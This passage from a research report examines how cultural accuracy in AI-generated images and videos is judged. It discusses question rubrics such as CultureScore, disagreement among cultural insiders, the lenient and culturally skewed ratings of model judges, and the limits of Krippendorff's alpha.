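Gestures are easier to judge in motion than in a still picture. In *CultureScore*, Rani, Dai and colleagues (2026) evaluated generated videos based on the 981 prompts from Nayak and colleagues' dataset. They split each prompt into identity (who is shown), context (the setting) and behaviour. Gemini 3 Flash wrote 9,288 yes-or-no questions, and a check for false claims about the culture removed about 5% of them. Qwen3-VL-235B then answered the remaining questions about the videos.

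The researchers told Gemini to include the necessary knowledge in each question. Their example asks whether a person is wearing a kimono with "left-over-right wrapped lapels". A judge with no information about Japanese funeral customs could use that question to reject the kimono market poster. It would also reject an accurate video of a funeral in which the dead person's kimono was wrapped right over left, unless somebody had added the exception.

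To check the questions, Rani and colleagues recruited 45 people, five in each of nine countries. On average, they found 16% of the questions about context irrelevant, 22% of those about identity and 31% of those about behaviour. The figure for behaviour was 56% in Japan and 7% in Germany. Each person saw videos for only three prompts, so one or two odd questions could account for much of that gap.

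One behaviour question for a video of an Indian woman leading a company meeting was whether she made "fluid, open-palmed hand gestures that originate from the elbows" in time with her speech. A manager who kept her hands on the table would fail without breaking any norm. Gemini had turned one way of behaving into a requirement. A check for false cultural claims might not catch this, because many Indian managers do gesture as they talk.

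The behaviour questions nevertheless predicted people's judgements best, with a correlation of 0.25, compared with 0.21 for identity and 0.04 for context. Only the behaviour correlation was statistically significant. The researchers had excluded questions that most raters found irrelevant, which may have helped. The context questions may have been relevant but of little use for ranking if all three videos for a prompt had a suitable setting.

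Even 0.25 is a weak correlation, and UnifiedReward reached 0.22 using a single frame and no cultural questions. CultureScore's overall ranking of the three video generators also differed from people's. Raters liked the videos from Google's Veo 3.1 Fast best, but Veo had the lowest overall CultureScore, 51.0%, just below LTX-2's 51.4%. Veo did score highest for behaviour.

### What is lost in writing

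A norm can be written into a rubric if a breach leaves a visible sign that a stranger could recognise from a description. The kimono rule, the shape of a braille cell and the ban on four fish all meet this condition, however local the reasons behind them. Well-known stereotypes can also be written into a rubric, because people have written so much about them that a language model can list them.

Norms about how much of something is acceptable are harder to write into a rubric. Two people, a rubric author and a researcher who had not taken part in the workshops, applied Johnson and colleagues' rubrics to the same pictures. One criterion says that a kasavu saree must not have heavy embellishments, and they agreed on it for only 58% of the pictures. The author remembered that participants had accepted a patterned gold border but disliked decoration on the rest of the cloth, while the other researcher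 took the rule to forbid all decoration.

For pictures of guide canes, the two people's overall verdicts matched 64% of the time, while GPT-4o's matched the author's 84% of the time. The two people disagreed partly because the rubric required the cane to have "sections that are a white color", which the second researcher took to mean at least two sections. A judge can therefore disagree with people because of how the rubric is worded.

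Better wording would fix the rule about white sections, and "no decoration outside the border" would be clearer than "heavy". But the next unusual saree could need another exception, since no rule states all its exceptions in advance. Johnson and colleagues suggest giving example pictures and guidance on borderline cases to the people who apply a rubric. Examples could show what "heavy" means in a way the word alone does not, and a model could learn from them too.

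Other knowledge is lost because it does not fit a yes-or-no format. Blind participants consistently preferred notetakers with braille keyboards to those with ordinary ones, partly because braille keyboards emphasise reading and writing by touch. The final rubric accepts both and cannot record that one is acceptable but less preferred. The researchers also left out criteria that participants strongly disagreed about, such as whether a cane could have red tape. The rubrics therefore contain only the easier part of what people said, and even a judge that applied them perfectly could not assess whether the tape was appropriate.

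Norms that depend on a combination of circumstances, such as the one about jewellery at Press Club protests, are the hardest to put into a rubric. A separate rubric for every combination would be as unmanageable as the table of garments.

Rubrics are therefore most useful when somebody knows in advance what the picture will show. The volunteers in Kampong Chai Chee could have written one for a National Day banner in a few minutes, starting with a crescent and five stars on every flag. A company whose image generator accepts any prompt has a harder job, because it must first choose a rubric for each picture. To choose the one for protests, a judge has to recognise that the women outside the Press Club are protesting, not picnicking.

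## What happens when the people who know a culture disagree?

Johnson and colleagues could leave disputed criteria, such as whether a cane may have red tape, out of their rubrics. A judge that must accept or reject a whole picture cannot leave out the disputed points, and the sensible response to a dispute depends on its cause. One person may know a fact that the other does not. Each may be right about a different place. Or they may agree on the facts and still want different pictures.

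### Festivals, clothes and electricity poles

Qadri and colleagues' South Asian workshops produced all these kinds of disagreement. The Pakistani woman who had never heard of Nauroz in Lahore or Karachi only lacked information. Once the two northerners had described their celebrations, she had no reason to reject a picture of Pakistanis knocking eggs together.

The two northerners celebrated differently, but neither was mistaken. An Indian participant made a similar point about Ganesh Chaturthi, a Hindu festival that is massive in Mumbai, smaller in Bangalore and quiet in some families. Discussion doesn't remove such differences, but it shows what a prompt needs to specify, since a huge crowd might be right for the festival in Mumbai but wrong for a family in Bangalore.

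An argument about women's clothes was harder to settle. Some Pakistani participants worried that pictures of women in traditional clothes would suggest that Pakistan was not modern. The woman who had called a crop top "very me" did not share this worry, and said that pictures should "represent the culture as opposed to a small minority of women". A man replied that all the pictures showed the same culture, and that one in four could show a woman "from a modern society".

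She wanted the pictures to show what was typical, while he wanted the set to correct an impression of the country. Neither disputed what Pakistani women wear. They could use a survey of clothing to check whether one in four was too many, but he might want that one picture whatever the result.

The same group discussed how clean their cities should look. One participant asked whether they wanted AI to "wash away our sins" by leaving out the electricity poles, and decided that a flattering picture would not always be accurate. Another said that ambassadors would want the best images of Pakistan, "but we want to have stray cats" and poles. Everyone in the group knew that the streets had both. A tourist office and a resident could reach opposite verdicts on the same picture of a spotless street because they wanted it for different purposes.

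Qadri and colleagues call disagreements about what an image should represent "ontological", to distinguish them from gaps in knowledge. They report that discussion helped to resolve some of these too, but that not every dialogue ended in consensus. This is unsurprising, because the people arguing about poles already had the same information, so filling gaps in knowledge could not settle their dispute. They could only persuade one another to care about something else, or find a compromise such as one picture in four.

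Disputes about an image's purpose also matter less for social incoherence than for connotation. Neither a street without poles nor a woman in traditional dress breaks a social norm, so objections to them are about connotation. Whether people go boating at a gurdwara is a question of social coherence, and the answer does not depend on who commissioned the picture.

### Two groups with different standards

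In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) measured how far apart the standards of two countries can be. Convenience-store food, for instance, suggests low quality in the United States but fresh, reliable meals in China. The study's dataset, Voir Dire, has 626 generated pictures of food, fashion and architecture, half American and half mainland Chinese. Each American picture has a Chinese counterpart with the same question, which asks for an evaluation, such as how good or appropriate something looks. For example, people might judge a celebratory meal from each country.

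Five US and five mainland Chinese annotators answered each question on a scale from 1 to 5. Agreement within each group was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 among the Americans and 0.74 among the Chinese, but the correlation between the two groups' ratings was −0.12. The ratings differed by 1.77 points on average, and by 2.89 points on Chinese food. Both groups also placed each picture on a scale from Chinese to American, and these answers nearly matched, so the groups judged the pictures differently even though they recognised the same things in them.

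The correlation of −0.12 makes the groups look more opposed than they were. On average, the Americans rated American pictures 2.20 points higher than Chinese ones, and the Chinese rated Chinese pictures 0.85 points higher than American ones, which pulls the overall correlation down. Among pictures of the same subject and country, the correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.39, so the groups agreed slightly about which pictures were better.

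Lee and colleagues also chose questions that would divide people. They dropped one about whether a navy suit was appropriate for a law firm, because both groups gave it top marks, and another about a cup of instant noodles. We therefore can't use the dataset to estimate how often Americans and Chinese people disagree. The ten annotators were all between 24 and 30 and knew both cultures well, which may have narrowed the gap between the groups. The gap probably wasn't caused by using generated pictures, because 60 real photographs divided the groups about as much as generated pictures of the same subjects.

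None of this shows that people disagree about cultural errors. For example, if an American finds the Chinese meal in a picture unappetising, that doesn't mean the picture contains a mistake.

### Why the model judges were closer to the more generous group

Lee and colleagues asked six models the same questions, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6. The table shows how far the models' ratings were from each group's, in points on the five-point scale.

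| Pictures | Average distance from US ratings | Average distance from Chinese ratings |
|---|---|---|
| American | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| Chinese | 1.83 | 0.94 |

The models' ratings were closer to the Americans' on American pictures and to the Chinese group's on Chinese pictures. This may be simply because the models rarely give low ratings, rather than because they have insider knowledge. Depending on the model, only 6% to 16% of the ratings were a 1 or a 2, whereas the US group's rating was 2 or lower for 213 of the 626 pictures. Suppose the Americans give a picture of a convenience-store meal 1.5, the Chinese give it 4, and a model that avoids low ratings gives it 3.5. The model is closer to the Chinese rating even if it has no information about Chinese shops.

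The Chinese group rated most of the disputed pictures in this dataset higher than the American group did. With a different selection of pictures, the same habit could have put the models closer to the Americans. The models hardly distinguished between the countries, rating American pictures only 0.16 points higher on average.

A judge that avoids low ratings would usually do harm when the errors are cultural, because local people tend to be stricter than strangers. A stranger may enjoy a picture of boats at a gurdwara that a Sikh would reject, and the judge's rating would be closer to the stranger's.

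Lee and colleagues tried to correct the models by telling them to answer as a typical American or a typical Chinese person. The ratings moved in the expected direction, but not far enough. When answering as Americans, five of the six models still gave Chinese pictures ratings closer to the Chinese group's. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models lean towards one culture's norms as well as avoiding low ratings. The experiment does not separate these two tendencies very well, because the models still avoided low ratings when given a persona. Even with the most effective American persona, they gave a 1 or a 2 to only about a quarter of the pictures that the US group had rated that low.

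They also showed the models five example pictures with human ratings, one for each point on the scale, which should have made it clear that a 1 was allowed. But for Chinese pictures, the share of 1s and 2s stayed the same or fell slightly, while the share of 5s rose by four to seven percentage points. The results were nearly the same whether the example ratings came from Americans or from Chinese people. A few example ratings from a group were therefore not enough to make a model's ratings follow that group's standards.

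### What low agreement can and cannot show

Agreement was much lower among the people who rated everyday scenes from their own countries for Nayak and colleagues. Alpha was 0.32 for how well a picture matched its prompt, 0.28 for image quality and 0.36 for the overall score. People can give a picture different scores without disagreeing about the picture itself, so these low values don't show that whether it suits Poland or India is only a matter of opinion.

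Some raters, like the two who objected to the pierogi, found the same fault but gave different scores for it. Others noticed different things. One Indian rater said that the children in a Sikh classroom looked foreign, while another said that Sikh girls don't wear turbans. Two proofreaders may likewise find different misprints on a page, and all of them can be real. (Some Sikh girls do wear turbans, so the second rater may have been describing only the families they knew.)

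The way alpha works also affects the comparison with Voir Dire:

Alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose two people accept or reject 100 pictures and disagree on ten. If each rejects 50 pictures, alpha is about 0.80. If each rejects only ten, alpha is about 0.45, although they agree on 90 pictures in both cases. Agreement by chance is more likely when nearly everything passes, so the same number of disagreements lowers alpha more. The pictures in Voir Dire split opinion widely, while Nayak and colleagues' raters gave full marks 56% of the time. Some of the difference between the alphas may come from this difference in the mix of verdicts and not from the people.

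The Swiss group's results in the study by Kiden and colleagues show that alpha is a poor guide to whether a question has an answer. Its members found every image stereotyped and none demeaning, so their alpha on both questions was a perfect 1.00. Their alpha on coherence was −0.26, worse than chance, even though one of the things they disagreed about, whether lederhosen are Swiss, has a clear answer.

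What low agreement does show is that one person's score is an unreliable guide. If the disagreement is random, asking more people solves the problem. Treating alpha as the reliability of a single rater, a standard formula gives the reliability of an average of k raters:

Reliability of the average = kα / (1 + (k − 1)α)

With an alpha of 0.32, averaging three raters' scores gives a reliability of 0.59, and averaging ten gives 0.82. But the formula assumes that all raters are estimating the same answer. If half of them give the convenience-store meal 1.5 and half give it 4, a thousand raters will produce a very stable average of 2.75, a score that none of them gave. Researchers therefore need to check whether different groups of raters give different scores before averaging them.

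### Older and younger, insiders and outsiders

People who know a culture can disagree by age. In Nayak and colleagues' study, raters aged 45 and over gave pictures an average of 0.68 out of 1 for matching the prompt, compared with 0.75 from those aged 18 to 24. Splitting the raters at random produced gaps of only about 0.01. In Chile, the older group averaged 0.45 and the youngest 0.77, but the 35 Chilean raters had an average age of 31, so the older group may have been only a few people.

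Nayak and colleagues suggest that older people may be more deeply rooted in their culture. They may also mark more strictly or dislike AI pictures more, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. If older raters mentioned customs that younger ones never did, that would be better evidence of a difference in knowledge. Sex mattered less overall, and its effect varied by country. Women gave higher scores than men in Chile but lower scores in China.

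Kiden and colleagues' discussions suggest some reasons for such splits. The only woman in the Nigerian group, who was also the only member still living in Nigeria, found a picture of a Nigerian person demeaning, but the two men did not. In the South Korean group, only the youngest member objected to pictures that gave people double eyelids, a feature tied to pressure about looks in South Korea. Irish people living abroad minded the repeated pints of Guinness more than those at home, because the pictures reminded them of slights they had experienced abroad. These are anecdotes from groups of about three, but in each case people saw the same thing and differed over what it implied.

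Agreement was highest in the Irish and Pakistani groups, which consisted of women of similar ages. Researchers can therefore raise agreement by recruiting people who resemble one another, and the narrow age range in Voir Dire may also have raised it. A high alpha from such a group is weak evidence about the rest of the country.

Studies that directly compare insiders with outsiders are harder to find. For *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, Hall, Bell and colleagues (2024) collected over 65,000 annotations from people in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia. The real and generated pictures showed six common things, such as cars, cooking pots and shopfronts. For part of the study, one person in each region looked at every picture and said which regions had objects or backgrounds like those in it. People in different places often disagreed about whether an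 exaggerated, stereotypical picture was representative of a region. Some relied on what they already knew, while others looked things up.

The study confirms that the choice of raters affects the result, but it defined insiders broadly. A person anywhere in Africa counted as an insider for a picture of "a car in Africa". Most of the pictures also showed single objects, so the results cannot show whether outsiders are at a greater disadvantage when they judge behaviour. Nobody appears to have tested that yet.

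### Is a nation a culture?

Most of the studies in this report recruit "local people" by country, and critics object that a country is not a culture. In *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 20 cultural tests for language models. They found tests that treated countries as cultures, let a few annotators stand for a whole group, and counted the majority's answer as correct. One test put Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label. They argue that borders come from politics and colonial history, and that people within them disagree about their customs all the time. A test that discards this disagreement misrepresents the culture. The same objection applies to tests that use pictures, though they did not review any.

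Writing customs down may also fix them in place. *Culture is Not Trivia* (2025) surveyed the limitations reported in 57 papers on culture and language technology. In 12% of them, the researchers acknowledged that their tests were static although culture keeps changing. *Culture is Everywhere* (2025) adds that a fixed set of examples doesn't easily capture people's different ideas of what is good. If a judge with an outdated rubric rejects accurate pictures, a developer who trains a generator on its scores will spread the mistake.

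Researchers who use countries as a proxy for cultures have a partial defence. Nayak and colleagues argue that people in one country share a good deal of knowledge and many norms, and they accept that the approach can overlook minorities and people living abroad. The defence is stronger for some norms than for others. Iceland's police go unarmed throughout the country because they belong to a national institution, and a national flag represents the whole country by definition, but clothing and festivals are much more local.

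AlKhamissi and colleagues recommend keeping the nation as one layer among many, alongside local communities and groups that cross borders. Prompts often name a nation, so a judge has to interpret phrases like "a person in Pakistan". One reasonable rule would be to accept a picture if it is right for some substantial group there, even if others find it strange. The egg contest would pass, but so would every picture of a bearded man. The rule therefore needs a separate check on the impression a whole set of pictures gives.

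The risk of fixing customs in place is a practical problem as well as one of principle, because criteria need updating. A developer can record a date and a place for each criterion and ask people again later. Kiden and colleagues designed their procedure so that the same groups, or new ones, could repeat it as customs and generators change. But paying for this is difficult, especially in places that few companies regard as markets.

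The objection also weakens the case for relying on any single insider. If knowledge of Pakistan is spread unevenly among Pakistanis, a model trained on accounts from Skardu as well as Lahore might have information about an egg contest that a graduate from Punjab has never heard of. The model would still have to determine which account applied to a given picture.

### What to do with a split verdict

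Lee and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's agreement with each group separately. In their example, a judge's ratings have a correlation of 0.50 with Americans' ratings and 0.10 with Chinese people's. Calling this judge moderately good at predicting "human" judgement would hide that it is nearly useless for predicting Chinese people's ratings. Hall and colleagues similarly advise against reducing ratings to a majority vote, and suggest asking people both inside and outside the region. AlKhamissi and colleagues would go further and let a test have several correct answers, with communities helping to decide which disputes matter.

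Reporting each group's ratings separately preserves real differences but also mistakes. If the woman from Punjab had rated the egg contest alone, the results would have recorded her rejection as the view of people from Punjab. It is also hard to know how finely to divide the raters. Five regions, three age groups and two sexes make 30 groups, and five raters in each would mean 150 people for one country.

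Qadri and colleagues prefer to have people discuss images together. A Sri Lankan participant said that five people given the same image would each point out different elements, and that discussing it would give them all "a more keen eye" for the next one. Discussion is the only one of these methods that lets raters fill the gaps in one another's knowledge. But Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that it is slow, and they did not measure whether verdicts improved afterwards. A confident speaker may also talk others out of a correct objection.

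Johnson and colleagues kept only the criteria that everyone accepts, which makes a judge easier to build and test. But such a judge can't assess the disputed cases, which may be the ones users most need help with.

Researchers can use these methods in sequence. People could first rate the pictures on their own, so that their first impressions are recorded, and then explain their reasons to one another and correct factual mistakes. Kiden and colleagues followed roughly this order. Researchers could then report the remaining differences by group. A vision-language model can also describe a split in words instead of reducing it to a single number. For the egg contest, the most useful verdict would be that the scene is familiar in Skardu but might puzzle people in Lahore.
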